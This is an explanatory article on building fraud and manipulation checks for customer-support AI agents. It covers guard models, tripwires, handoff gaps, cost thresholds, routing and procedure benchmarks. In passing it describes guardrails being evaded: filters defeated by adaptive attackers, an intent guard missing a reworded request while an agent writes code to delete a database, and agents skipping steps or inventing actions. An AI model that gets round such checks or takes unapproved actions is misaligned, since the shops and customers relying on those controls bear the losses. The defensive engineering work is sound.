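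This matters for abuse and fraud checks in customer support, where honest people use alarming words. NatWest's customers write to report fraud, so its checks have to let through relevant accusations, as well as harmless mentions of protected characteristics such as religion. Atreya and colleagues report over 98% accuracy in detecting prompt injection and hate speech. Accuracy combines harmful messages missed with harmless messages blocked, so readers can't tell from it how many honest customers the bank would stop.

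The "fraud" category in a guard model's list of harms also covers less than a shop might hope. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compared general guard models on 7,232 prompts and published the instructions it gave them. One policy prohibits requests for help with theft, fraud or scams, and harmful depictions of them. A customer who lies about a refund isn't asking the agent to explain fraud or describing it.

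Uber's figures come closest to everyday use. Among the models Pal and colleagues considered, the small Qwen2.5-3B let through only 11% of general attacks but blocked between a third and a half of honest requests. They chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, which let through 15% of the attacks but approved at least 99% of honest requests. They report that in production the guard wrongly blocks under 1% and wrongly allows under 2%. Attackers who learn how a particular filter behaves and adapt to it still often defeat it.

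### Requests spread over several messages

A customer can ask for a refund in one message, mention a gift card in the next and bring up an earlier approval after a refusal. A check that examines each message separately may find nothing wrong with any of them. False alarms also add up over a conversation. If the check wrongly flags 1% of honest messages, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in about 9.6% of honest ten-message conversations (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

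*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested the same detector with and without the user's earlier messages, counting a conversation as flagged if any turn triggered it. When the detector saw only the current message, it missed 6.3% of harmful conversations and flagged 51.2% of harmless ones. With the earlier messages included, it missed 4.2% and flagged 22.0%, which is still far too many false alarms for a shop.

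Rereading the whole conversation at each turn takes a lot of computation because a standard model compares every token with every other. Hu and colleagues calculate that 24 turns of 256 tokens each, or 6,144 tokens in total, require about 38 million comparisons per layer. Their detector first encodes each turn separately, which takes about 1.6 million comparisons. A second, smaller model then reads the sequence of turn summaries and can also use individual words from the turns. On 14,038 conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of attacks with a precision of 95.9%, and it had half the false alarm rate of Claude Opus 4.7, its strongest competitor.

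Long conversations still exceed what these checks can read. Zscaler's detector keeps the latest 24 turns, and OpenAI's override check reads the last ten by default. The shop should therefore record a refusal outside the chat so that a later step can still find it.

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes how to choose a threshold for a whole conversation. The system updates a score after each turn and ends the conversation when the score crosses the threshold. To set the threshold, the developer collects n attack conversations, marks where each becomes unsafe, and picks the least strict threshold that stops at least a share γ(n + 1)/n of them in time. With 99 attacks and a target γ of 95%, the threshold has to stop at least 95 of the 99. The method then guarantees at least a 95% probability of stopping a new attack in time.

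The guarantee assumes that new attacks come from the same mix as the collected ones, which may not hold once customers change their approach. It also covers only attacks, so a threshold that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it. The number of honest customers cut off depends on how well the underlying score separates them from attackers.

### Languages other than English

Guard models often get worse outside English. Earlier tests summarized in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) suggest that mixing languages can also weaken safety behaviour. The cause seems to be largely the training data. In *CultureGuard* (2025), an English-trained guard from NVIDIA averaged an F1 of 64% across languages, while a guard trained from the same base model on multilingual data averaged 82%.

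At least one guard model detects prompt injections about as well in Russian as in English. HiveTraceGuard-Pro measured recall in both languages and found that NVIDIA's newer eight-billion-parameter Nemotron guard caught 85% of injections in English and 87% in Russian. Recall for three other guard models was 4 to 13 percentage points lower in Russian.

False alarms can rise as well. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how guard models can learn to give text a higher unsafe score just because it is in a non-Latin script. Its training data includes harmless text in many languages to prevent this. Without such training, a question about a parcel might look more suspicious in Arabic or Thai than in English. NatWest avoids this by rejecting messages in other languages, but a shop with international customers needs to measure recall and false alarms separately for each language it serves.

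### The limit of reading only the words

The $240 request is on topic and contains no override attempt, so it has nothing that relevance checks or classifiers trained on such attempts are designed to detect. A pattern rule matches the email address in it, but an email address is not evidence of dishonesty.

OpenAI's override check might flag a customer who writes "an earlier agent approved it," because its definition of an attack includes social engineering and appeals to exceptional circumstances. But it would then also flag customers for whom that was true.

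Suppose 100 customers send this exact message, and 90 of them really have an approval. A check that sees only the words has no basis for scoring them differently. If the threshold is below their shared score, the check stops all 100, so its recall and false alarm rate are both 100%. If the threshold is above that score, both rates are zero. Adding randomness to the decision only gives points between those two, so on these customers the check's ROC curve is the diagonal, with an AUC of 0.5. A larger model or a better training set can't change this, because the difference between the two groups isn't in the input.

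Dishonest customers may, on average, push harder or explain too much. A classifier could learn this pattern and detect dishonesty somewhat better than chance. But it would be relying on writing style, so it would also stop some honest customers because they sound anxious or long-winded.

A model screening the input could still mark the message's requests for a new gift card and a new email address for the action check, without stopping the conversation. The shop could also give the model the order record and the log of exceptions, but the model would then only duplicate the action check's comparison, which ordinary code can do faster and more predictably.

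## Tripwires that halt a conversation

A guardrail can flag the $240 request as suspicious, but other software has to stop the request. In the Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the guardrail passes its result to that software through a tripwire, a yes-or-no signal that halts the run if it is yes.

### How a yes becomes a halt

OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the SDK's documentation, describes a guardrail as an ordinary function that the developer writes. An input guardrail receives the same input as the agent and runs the developer's test on it. It returns a yes-or-no field called tripwireTriggered and, optionally, details such as the checking model's reasoning. If the field is true, the SDK raises an exception (an error signal that interrupts the program), and the run ends without a reply.

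The application around the agent has to catch the exception and decide how to respond. It could show the customer a fixed message, open a ticket or bring in a person. The exception's details should stay in the log, because a dishonest customer could use them to work out which check fired.

The yes-or-no field is easy to set backwards. OpenAI's example of a support agent includes a check for customers who want help with maths homework. In the SDK documentation, the code sets the field to true when the message is *not* about homework, so it would block ordinary customers and let homework requests through. The comparison is correct in OpenAI's guide to human review. Developers should therefore test every tripwire with a message that should trip it and one that should not.

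A guardrail can also crash. The SDK then raises a different exception and the run stops, whereas OpenAI's separate Guardrails library lets the message through by default. The application can retry, but OpenAI's *Running agents*, from the SDK's TypeScript documentation, warns that input guardrails run only on the first user input of a run. To retry an input guardrail, the application has to start again with the original message, because resuming from a saved state skips the check. An output guardrail can run again from the saved state without another call to the agent's model.

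A tripwire stops the current run, but the customer can still continue the conversation. According to *Running agents*, a page in OpenAI's general developer documentation, one run covers one turn of the conversation. The customer's next message starts a new run, and nothing in the SDK prevents it. In the simple chat example from the TypeScript documentation, the application saves the conversation history only after a run finishes. If a tripwire interrupts the run, the blocked message never enters that history, so the agent has no record of it when the customer tries again. To halt the whole conversation, the application has to record the block itself, for example as a hold on refunds for that order.

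### Parallel and blocking checks

By default, the SDK starts an input check and the agent at the same time. If the check takes 1.5 seconds and the agent takes 4, the customer waits 4 seconds instead of 5.5. But OpenAI warns that the agent may have already called tools by the time the tripwire fires. If one of those calls issued a refund, the exception ends the run but doesn't reverse the refund.

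The risk grows as the check takes longer. OpenAI's override check takes a median of 7.4 seconds with gpt-5, which could be long enough for an agent to look up an order and issue a gift card. The customer would then receive both the gift card and a message that the shop had blocked the request. If the application saved no history for that run, the order record would be the agent's only evidence of the gift card on its next run.

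In blocking mode, the check finishes before the agent starts. A triggered tripwire therefore prevents every tool call and saves the cost of running the agent, but each honest customer waits an extra 1.5 seconds per message. OpenAI recommends blocking when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and parallel checks when a fast reply matters more than avoiding some wasted work.

A shop can get most of the benefits of both speed and safety by running the message check in parallel with the agent and putting a separate check on each tool that changes state. The agent can look up the order while the message check runs, but it can't move money until the tool's own check has passed. This works only if the tool's check is good enough alone, because it doesn't wait for the message check to finish unless the developer makes it wait.

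In OpenAI's Guardrails library, a check that has to finish before the agent starts belongs in the "preflight" stage, not the parallel "input" stage.

### What a handoff leaves unchecked

Suppose the shop gives its triage agent a check for override attempts and its refund agent a check for refund fraud. A customer's first message goes to the triage agent, which hands the conversation to the refund agent. The handoff happens inside the run, and input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the last.

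For the customer's second message, the application has to choose which agent starts the new run. If it keeps the refund agent in charge, the coverage changes:

| Check | First message (triage agent starts) | Second message (refund agent starts) |
|---|---|---|
| Triage agent's input check | Runs | Doesn't run |
| Refund agent's input check | Doesn't run | Runs |
| Triage agent's output check | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |
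| Refund agent's output check | Runs | Runs |
| Check on the refund tool | Runs if an agent calls the tool | Runs if an agent calls the tool |

Each message gets only one of the two input checks. If the customer asks for the refund in the first message, the refund agent can pay it before the fraud check has run. An application that starts every run with the triage agent would never run the fraud check.

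Developers using the SDK can partly fix this by attaching guardrails to the run instead of an agent. These guardrails check the customer's message and the final reply, whichever agents are involved, but not the tool calls in between.

Tool guardrails are attached to the tool, so they run at every call, whichever agent makes it. They can allow the call, reject it and send the agent a message instead of a result, or raise an exception that halts the run. According to OpenAI's *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of the SDK's guide, they apply only to function tools, which are functions the developer has written and registered. They don't cover the handoff itself or hosted tools, and they can't be set directly on an agent that another agent calls as a tool. For an agent called as a tool, the shop should put the check on the refund tool inside that agent. If the refund tool is hosted, the check has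 to go in the refund software.

Adding the Guardrails library to an agent doesn't close the gap either. Its wrapper for the SDK runs the prompt injection check around each tool call, but runs its other checks only at the agent's input and output. If the library finds a violation at a tool, by default it rejects the call and lets the agent explain the problem to the customer. OpenAI provides a setting that halts the run instead.

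### Signals of refund fraud

Published examples mostly have tripwires for problems other than refund fraud. VentureBeat's *OpenAI open sourced a new customer service agent framework* describes a sample airline system in which one guardrail blocks off-topic requests, such as a request for a poem, and another blocks attempts to extract the agent's instructions. A shop therefore has to build its own tripwires for refund fraud, and most of them need records as well as the chat.

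| Signal | What to compare | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed approval with no record | Log of exceptions and staff notes | A member of staff promised the refund and forgot to log it |
| Changed payout destination | Original payment method and destinations on file | The customer's bank has closed the old account |
| Repeated claims | Earlier claims and refusals for the same order, in every channel | The replacement was faulty too |
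| Many small refunds | Number and total value over several months | A frequent shopper, or a faulty batch |
| Recent change of contact details | Date of the change, and whether the old address confirmed it | A new job or phone number |

Each signal needs a precise condition. A customer's claim that someone approved a refund matters only if the refund would break the rules without that approval. If the customer asks on day 10 for a refund to the original card, the shop owes it anyway, and halting the conversation because there is no record of the approval would only annoy the customer. Similarly, a new email address is ordinary unless a request to send money to a new destination follows it.

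Catching repeated claims requires a record that outlasts the chat. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026), a *Workers' Daily* report, describes a clothing seller in China who pointed out to a buyer what was wrong with a suspicious photo of a destroyed garment. The buyer dropped the claim at once, but filed it again the next day and asked the shopping platform to step in. The seller refused again, but the platform paid.

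The same article shows why small refunds deserve a tripwire. A court in Hunan province convicted a man of fraud for obtaining more than 100 refunds with AI-generated photos that falsely showed his fruit was rotten. The fruit was worth a little over 16,000 yuan, roughly 160 yuan an order, so a limit on the size of a single refund would have done little to stop him. Counting refunds per account would have exposed the pattern if he used only one account. A lawyer quoted in the article warns that people can open new accounts after a platform closes their old ones. The shop could instead count refunds per payment card or delivery address, though counting by address would also flag honest customers who share one, such as families or students in a hall.

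### Why most alarms are false

If 50 of 10,000 conversations are fraudulent, a tripwire with 90% recall and a 2% false alarm rate will catch 45 of them. It will also halt 199 of the 9,950 honest conversations. Of its 244 alarms, 45 (18%) will be correct.

Before any check, the odds of fraud are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. An alarm multiplies those odds by the recall divided by the false alarm rate, which is 0.9 / 0.02 = 45. The new odds are 45 to 199, which is the same 18% probability. It is still low after a 45-fold increase in the odds because fraud was so rare to begin with.

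The same arithmetic shows how weaker signals combine. Suppose a changed payout destination is 12 times as common in fraudulent conversations as in honest ones, and a recent change of contact details is 10 times as common. The first signal alone gives odds of 12 to 199, or a 5.7% chance of fraud. If the signals are independent, the two together give 120 to 199, or 38%. The true figure is probably lower because the signals are not fully independent in practice. An honest customer who has just changed banks and moved house may update both details at once.

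Moving the tripwire to a point where fraud is more common makes a much larger share of its alarms correct. The National Retail Federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025), written with the returns company Happy Returns, reports that 9% of all returns are fraudulent. If that share held among 10,000 refund requests, the same tripwire would catch 810 of 900 fraudulent requests and stop 182 of 9,100 honest customers, so 82% of its alarms would be correct.

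A shop shouldn't count on the 9% figure, because it covers the whole retail industry and much of that fraud may leave no trace in a chat. Happy Returns also has a commercial interest in the problem. *AI takes on return fraud as holiday returns surge* (Knutsson, 2025) reports that the company is testing an AI tool that flags fraudulent returns before refunds go out.

A shop can test how accurate its tripwires are before letting them halt conversations. The Guardrails library has a setting that suppresses the exception, and OpenAI's *Tripwires* explains that the application must then read the results itself. The shop could run its tripwires this way for a month and have staff review the alarms. To estimate recall, staff would also have to review a sample of conversations that raised no alarm, and with fraud at 0.5%, that sample has to be large. The shop must then turn the exceptions back on,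 because a suppressed tripwire blocks nothing unless the application acts on the result.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if fraud costs much more than a delay. Let p be the probability that a request is fraudulent, C the cost of stopping an honest customer, and L the loss if a fraud goes through. Stopping the request has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and letting it through has an expected cost of pL. Stopping is cheaper when

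pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + L).

This is a simple case of the rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), and it assumes that stopping a fraud and serving an honest customer both cost nothing.

If a false alarm costs the shop $8 in staff time and goodwill, halting a $240 refund is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 8 / 248, or 3.2%. For a $15 refund, the threshold is 8 / 23, or 35%. The example tripwire's alarms are right 18% of the time, so halting is worthwhile for the large refund but not the small one. If all 50 frauds were for $240, the tripwire would save $10,800 and its false alarms would cost $1,592. If they were all for $15, it would save $675 and its false alarms would cost the same.

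The $8 cost of a false alarm is a guess, and a shop could set it too low by counting only staff time. For the $240 refunds, the tripwire stops paying for itself when a false alarm costs about $54, which is plausible if some of the customers it stops never return. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing an honest customer costs $20.

L also needs some care, because it isn't always the refund amount:

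- If the customer returns goods that the shop can resell for $150, a $240 refund loses $90, and the threshold rises to 8.2%.
- If the agent would have refused 60% of these frauds unaided, a tripwire on the incoming message saves an average of $96 per fraud, and the threshold is 7.7%. A tripwire on the refund tool fires only after the agent has decided to pay, so the full $240 is at stake.
- If the shop expects an account to make another 15 false claims of $15 after this one, stopping it now saves $240, and the threshold falls from 35% to 3.2%.

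The last case matters most for tripwires meant to catch many small refunds. A threshold that depends only on the amount of each refund gives dishonest customers a reason to split a large claim into small ones.

Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics* applies Elkan's rule to 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. The tutorial sets the cost of refusing an honest payment at €10, adds €20 to the loss from each fraud, and counts the 2% commission the operator earns on honest payments. The best fraud-probability threshold for refusing a payment then ranges from about 33% for the smallest payments to about 2% for the largest.

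In a test on half of the data, accepting every payment earned €216,525, and a perfect detector would have earned €251,032. A trained model with the usual threshold of 50% earned €235,235, and lowering the threshold to 3% raised this to €238,123. Choosing the threshold by cost helped, but most of the gain came from using a model at all. The data contained no very large frauds, so the model had no examples of the frauds that would cost most to miss. Probabl suggests handling very large payments separately, and a shop could likewise hold every refund above a certain amount, whatever the model's score.

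### Scores that aren't probabilities

The rule works only if p is an accurate probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Elkan notes that one common type of classifier ranks cases well but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and recommends finding the best threshold by experiment.

Training data can distort the score too. Developers often train a fraud classifier on equal numbers of frauds and honest requests, because real fraud is too rare to learn from easily. A score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, then applies only where half of all requests are fraudulent. Elkan proves how to correct the score when only the share of frauds changes. In the shop, where the starting odds of fraud are 1 to 199 instead of 1 to 1, the corrected odds are 9 to 199, a 4.3% chance of fraud. That is high enough to stop a $240 refund but far too low to stop a $15 one. The correction assumes that frauds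 look the same as they did in training, which becomes less likely as dishonest customers change their approach.

### Softer responses than a halt

When a tripwire fires, the shop can ask for proof, pause the refund while a person looks at it, or pass the whole conversation to a person instead of refusing. In the SDK, the tool guardrail's rejection message can make the agent ask for a case number, and the approval feature can pause the run. The pause is set on the tool, so it works after a handoff or inside an agent that another agent calls.

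Milder responses lower the cost of a mistake but also stop fewer frauds. Suppose that asking for proof costs $2 per honest customer and makes half of the dishonest ones give up, while a full stop costs $8 per honest customer and stops all the dishonest ones. For a $240 refund, doing nothing is cheapest when the chance of fraud is below 1.6%, asking for proof is cheapest between 1.6% and 4.8%, and a full stop is cheapest above that. For a $15 refund, the shop should ask for proof between 21% and 44% and stop the conversation only above that. At 18%, the average for alarms in the earlier example, the shop should stop the $240 refund. It should pay the $15 refund without asking for proof, but add it to the customer's running total.

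Asking also works well for the many customers who are somewhat dishonest but not criminals. In the National Retail Federation's report, 45% of shoppers considered it acceptable to "bend the rules" when they return something. A neutral request for a case number lets such customers drop the claim without the shop accusing them.

Photos have become less useful as proof because they are now easy to fake. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg* (2026) describes a shopper who sent the bedding company Boll & Branch photos of torn sheets. The chief executive noticed that cotton doesn't tear that way and that one image carried an AI watermark. Staff then found a handful of similar images in other recent tickets. A more careful forger would have removed the watermark, and Practical Ecommerce warns that automated refund systems are especially likely to accept faked photos. Shops often let customers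 keep cheap or perishable goods because a return would cost more than the goods are worth, so nobody inspects the item.

Records that the shop or its partners hold are better evidence. For the $240 request, the agent can ask when and through which channel the earlier conversation happened, then search for it. An honest customer can usually answer, and the search can find an approval that a colleague forgot to log. For damaged goods, a law professor quoted by 肖 recommends that platforms compare the claim with packing videos, original product images and delivery records. He would let software handle small, ordinary claims first and send claims involving frequent refunds, new accounts or large orders to a person.

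But gathering such evidence takes time. A porcelain seller in the same article spent several days on one false claim, getting a packing video from the courier, consulting the police and arguing with the platform. She added no new products to her shop in the meantime. The tripwire in the example raises 244 alarms per 10,000 conversations. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 20 hours, and roughly four in five would involve honest customers. Reviewers who rarely find a problem may approve requests by habit, so a shop with few staff should reserve human review for refunds where the possible loss justifies it.

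A hard stop makes most sense when a staff member has already refused the same claim and the customer brings no new evidence, or when someone else may be using the account. If the contact details changed yesterday and today's request sends money to a new gift card, asking the customer to confirm by email doesn't protect the account, because the message would go to the new address. The shop should hold the payout and contact the account holder at the old address. A real customer who has lost access to that address can't respond, so a staff member has to verify them another way.

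## Routing between agents, fixed procedures and people

A staff member can verify a locked-out customer only if the orchestrator routes the request to them. This routing also determines which tools and checks apply to the rest of the conversation.

### Three ways to sort requests

In the triage pattern, a first agent reads the message and hands the conversation to a specialist agent. OpenAI's guide to building agents gives an example with specialists for technical support, sales and orders. Each handoff is a tool the triage agent can call. When it calls one, the specialist receives the conversation so far and takes over with the customer.

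In the manager pattern, one agent keeps the conversation and calls specialists as tools. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* presents the choice between this pattern and handoffs mainly as a question of who writes the reply. The choice can also affect what a refund specialist reads. After a handoff, the specialist normally reads the customer's own words, but when a manager calls it, it may read only a summary.

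In the third pattern, a classifier identifies the customer's intent, and ordinary code then starts a scripted procedure for it. A refund script could fetch the purchase date before doing anything else, and nothing a customer said could make it skip that step. But it would also fail honest customers whose situation its author didn't foresee, so it needs a way to transfer them to an agent or a person.

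Some systems mix these patterns. The customer-service agent in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) calls a language model only at fixed stages. At one stage the model identifies the customer's intent, and at a later one it chooses whether to select a known issue, ask a clarifying question or hand off to a person.

OpenAI recommends starting with a single agent and adding specialists only when a task needs different instructions, tools or policies. Each split adds prompts to maintain and places where someone has to approve something. Refunds are a good candidate for a split because they need stricter rules than most requests.

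### Giving the refund tool to one specialist

In OpenAI's triage example, only the order agent can start a refund. The technical support agent can search a knowledge base, and the sales agent can start a purchase. A customer who convinces the sales agent that the shop owes them $240 can get it to promise a refund but not to start one.

This separation protects much less against a customer who openly asks for a refund, because correct routing takes them straight to the agent with the tool. It can also fail when a manager agent can call the refund agent, because a customer who persuades the manager gets the refund requested on their behalf. The refund agent therefore has to check the records itself, whoever makes the request.

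A misrouted request can bypass those checks. Suppose the shop also has a general agent that can issue goodwill credit. If the orchestrator classifies the $240 request as a complaint, the general agent may grant the credit without applying the refund agent's 30-day rule.

Routers tend to send general-purpose agents requests meant for specialists. Gillespie and Perry (2026), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, tested routing in a workplace assistant as its catalogue grew from 10 agents to 110. On requests that didn't name a tool, GPT-5.4's F1 score fell from 58% to 42%. With the full catalogue, the most common error was sending a specialist's request to a general-purpose agent, which accounted for 19% of all routing predictions. Limiting the choice to the 20 tools whose descriptions best matched the request cut this error to 4% and raised F1 by 10 points.

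A shop with five clearly different specialists should route requests much better than an assistant with 110 agents and several competing email tools. Still, it makes sense to give the general agent no state-changing tools, so that a request sent there by mistake causes a delay rather than a financial loss.

Sometimes a company hasn't written down where a request should go. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) describes a test in which the company documents no longer said which team handles certain data exports. All seven agents built from those documents contained a guess, and 55 of the 61 wrong assignments happened on the first turn. The successful agents hadn't noticed the gap either; they had only put off assigning a team until they had collected the other details. A company should make a person the default destination for any request its routing rules don't cover.

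A routing choice that was correct at first can become wrong later. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) found that many risks in retail support don't show in the opening message. A customer may ask for "my default address", which the agent has to look up, or change the payment method after the agent has prepared the order change. A conversation that starts with a late parcel can turn into a refund claim, so the shop has to route again when the request changes. The check attached to the refund tool is a useful backstop because it still applies after a handoff.

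### Checking the route before anything runs

*Route Before Response* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) adds a check between the router's choice and the chosen service. In RouteBR, the paper's system for financial institutions, a model reads the conversation and names one service and, where needed, one object, such as an account. The model doesn't receive the rules or the customer's permissions, so they can't influence how it interprets the request.

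Code then confirms that the service and object exist and applies the company's rules in order of priority. If the rules allow the request, the code passes it to the service. Otherwise it asks for clarification, defers the request, hands it to a person or rejects it. The model may list second and third choices, but the code never tries them when the first is blocked. If it did, a customer without permission for one operation might get a different one that nobody had checked against the request.

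On 200 synthetic cases based on real patterns of requests, RouteBR reached exactly the right outcome 97.5% of the time. A router without the rules picked the right service in 94.0% of cases but reached the right final outcome in only 41.0%, because it couldn't detect when to stop. A model given the rules in its prompt scored 95.5%, four cases fewer than RouteBR, so most of the gain came from having the rules at all.

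RouteBR also stopped all 166 requests that it should have stopped, but with a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be almost 2%. The result also depends on the model's first choice, so if the model labels a refund as general support, the code applies the rules for general support.

### Intent guards and playbooks

IBM's open-source agent CUGA has a policy system that can either block a request or attach a procedure to it. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) calls the blocking part an intent guard, an input check that ends the run before the agent receives a forbidden request. A playbook adds step-by-step instructions to the agent's prompt when a customer asks for something the company allows.

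To find the right policy, the system first looks for keywords, which a company can combine with AND and OR. It then compares the meaning of the request with descriptions stored with the policies. Any policy above a set similarity threshold becomes a candidate. If there are several, a language model chooses one and returns a confidence score and a reason. Intent guards take priority over other policies, so the system blocks a request that matches both an intent guard and a playbook.

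A playbook can specify the order of the steps, the expected result of each and the tools the agent may use. In IBM's demonstration, a patient asks for nearby primary care doctors. The playbook has the agent look up the patient's insurance, translate "primary care" into the system's internal code and then search for doctors the insurance covers. A refund playbook could require the agent to fetch the order, compare the payout destination with the profile and search the log of exceptions before proposing a refund.

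In the same demonstration, the intent guard blocks a request to delete every contact in a customer database but misses a reworded version, and the agent writes code that would delete the database. A separate approval step scans that code for sensitive tool calls and pauses the run until a person confirms. Rewording the request doesn't get around this step because it examines the action. The intent guard wouldn't stop the $240 request even without rewording, because asking for a refund is allowed.

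On 27 health insurance tasks, the policy system raised the success rate from 75% to 100% with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, and from 81% to 96% with Claude Opus 4.5. On 26 harder office tasks, it raised the open model's success rate from 49% to 82%. These figures measure task completion, not resistance to attacks. Some of the policies also seem closely fitted to the tests. For example, one warned the agent about particular services that kept returning errors.

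### Following a procedure to the end

Once the orchestrator has chosen a procedure, the agent still has to follow it. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra et al., 2026) introduces JourneyBench, which measures how well agents do this in 703 simulated conversations with an online shop, a lender and a telecom company. (IVR is the technology behind automated phone menus.) JourneyBench represents each procedure as a graph in which the result of one task determines the next. For example, a loan application has to go through identity, credit and risk checks before a decision.

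A conversation scores zero if the agent leaves out a tool call, adds one or makes them in the wrong order. Otherwise, the score is the share of details in the calls that are correct. An agent that makes the right calls with seven of eight details correct scores 0.875, but a single unnecessary lookup would reduce its score to zero. A low score therefore doesn't always mean the agent did anything dangerous.

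Balaji and colleagues compared two designs. In one, the agent's prompt contains the whole procedure and all the tools. In the other, an orchestrator gives the agent one step at a time, with only the tools for that step, and uses the tool results to select the next. GPT-4o averaged 0.564 with the first design and 0.717 with the second. Its scores varied greatly with the situation:

| Situation | Whole procedure at once | One step at a time |
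|---|---|---|
| All details available, all tools working | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer doesn't give a required detail | 0.309 | 0.530 |

The design made almost no difference when everything went well, but when something was missing, the agent with the whole procedure often continued anyway. This matters for manipulation because dishonest customers leave out facts on purpose, although the simulated customers in JourneyBench weren't trying to cheat.

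The models in this test date from 2024, but newer ones still have trouble with procedures. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) at the business phone company Dialpad tested 17 models on procedures extracted from real support calls. Each model already had the right procedure, so routing errors couldn't affect the results. GPT-5.4, the best of them, passed 90.6% of simple checks that it had used the required tools and finished properly. Five judge models, which also assessed whether it had followed the procedure and invented any actions, passed it only 45.0% of the time on average, with individual pass rates from 34% to 59%.

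### PolicyGuide

PolicyGuide adds a second model that keeps track of the procedure while the agent talks to the customer. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, first used a model to turn each written policy into a graph of required steps, then checked the graphs by hand. When the customer writes, and before the agent answers, the second model does the following:

1. It lists the customer's open requests and matches them with the records saved from earlier turns.
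2. For each request, it goes to the last saved step and checks whether the conversation now satisfies it.
3. It moves on through any steps that are already complete and stops at the first one that isn't.
4. It tells the agent what is missing, and ordinary code saves the new position.

Facts such as eligibility count only if a tool result confirms them, but the customer's own messages are enough to establish choices and consent. In the shop, a "yes" from the customer could therefore complete the confirmation step, but the claim that "an earlier agent approved it" could not complete the approval step.

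If the agent tries to make a change too early, the software removes the tool call and runs the second model again. It does this only once per customer message, so an agent that ignores the guidance and repeats the call can still make the change. A shop that wants a firm limit on refunds needs a separate action check behind PolicyGuide.

Kang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.4 on the three τ²-bench domains and compared it with PolicyGuard, which checks only proposed state-changing calls. The table gives pass^4, the chance that all four attempts at a task succeed, and the share of policy rules that require steps in a particular order.

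| Domain | Rules that require an order | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 5% | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Shop | 4% | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 54% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The telecom agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to change on the phone and then check that it worked. For much of this, the agent makes no state-changing call, so PolicyGuard has nothing to check. In the shop, the agent can verify most conditions in any order just before making the change. PolicyGuide's small advantage there isn't statistically significant.

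On a smaller set of 40 shop tasks, putting the graph in the agent's own prompt reduced pass^4 from 57.5% to 35.0%, whereas the full system reached 72.5%. Kang and colleagues also checked whether telecom agents had done the right things in the right order. With PolicyGuide, 56% of runs both solved the problem and followed the procedure, compared with 17.5% without a guard.

IBM's simulated dishonest customers succeeded in 8.7% of airline conversations with PolicyGuide, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 20% with no guard. Each system had only 80 conversations, so the two guards differ by three conversations, too few to show that PolicyGuide is safer than PolicyGuard.

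PolicyGuide is also slow and fairly expensive. In the shop domain, it cost $0.34 per conversation and raised the average length from 35 seconds to 194 seconds. The rules on refund dates and destinations don't depend on the order of the steps, so a shop that mainly wants to protect refunds can probably manage with an action check. PolicyGuide makes more sense for procedures such as account recovery, where the order matters.

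### What deployed systems use

Most deployed agents have had limited freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combines a survey with 20 detailed case studies. In 16 of the 20, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance and left the agent to work out how to do each one. Among surveyed agents, 68% took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene. Systems for outside customers were among the most restricted, with limits such as fixed sequences of actions and mandatory human approval. The data comes from April to November 2025, and developers may give newer models more freedom.

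Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, lets the model choose its next step. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco et al., 2026) describes how the bank turns its staff procedures into written routines for the agent. When a sequence of steps requires no judgment, the bank moves it into code. For example, a single tool checks both the delivery company's tracking and the bank's own order system, so the model can't skip either check.

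In live tests, customer satisfaction with Nubank's card-delivery agent rose by 37 percentage points, and the share of customers who didn't need a person rose by 29. But the version it replaced could only search help articles and transfer customers, so the improvement is little evidence of whether agents should choose freely or follow fixed procedures. The figures also don't measure how well the agent resists manipulation, which matters because it can send a replacement card to a new address.

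Papers on more restricted systems also report good results. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a system that learns procedures from the actions of support staff and leaves a case to them when its confidence is low. In a test with about 15,000 customers per group, it reduced staff's active working time by 39% without lowering the quality of support. Balaji and colleagues report that their step-by-step design handles more than 6,000 calls a day, but they don't give its error rate on those calls.

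None of these deployments compared the two approaches on the same requests or with dishonest customers. The stronger evidence for fixed steps comes from JourneyBench and the telecom tests. A sensible compromise for the shop would be to let the model run the conversation freely but require fixed steps before a refund or an account change.

### Sending a request to a person

Nubank's agents transfer a customer when the request falls outside their routines, they can't get the necessary data, or they have low confidence in their answer. Low confidence is a poor trigger for detecting fraud, because an agent that accepts a customer's false story may be very confident. The shop should also pause refunds based on conditions the agent can't influence, such as a new payout destination, a large amount or a claimed approval that isn't in the log.

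After a reviewer approves a refund, the application should resume the saved run. If it starts a new turn instead, the agent could propose a different refund. OpenAI's sample code approves every waiting call automatically to demonstrate the mechanism, so developers shouldn't copy it unchanged.

The order may change during the wait, for example if the customer gets a refund by phone, so the refund tool should check the records again just before it pays. Gupta and colleagues also design their tools so that repeating a call has no further effect. Otherwise, a retry after a network error could pay the customer twice.

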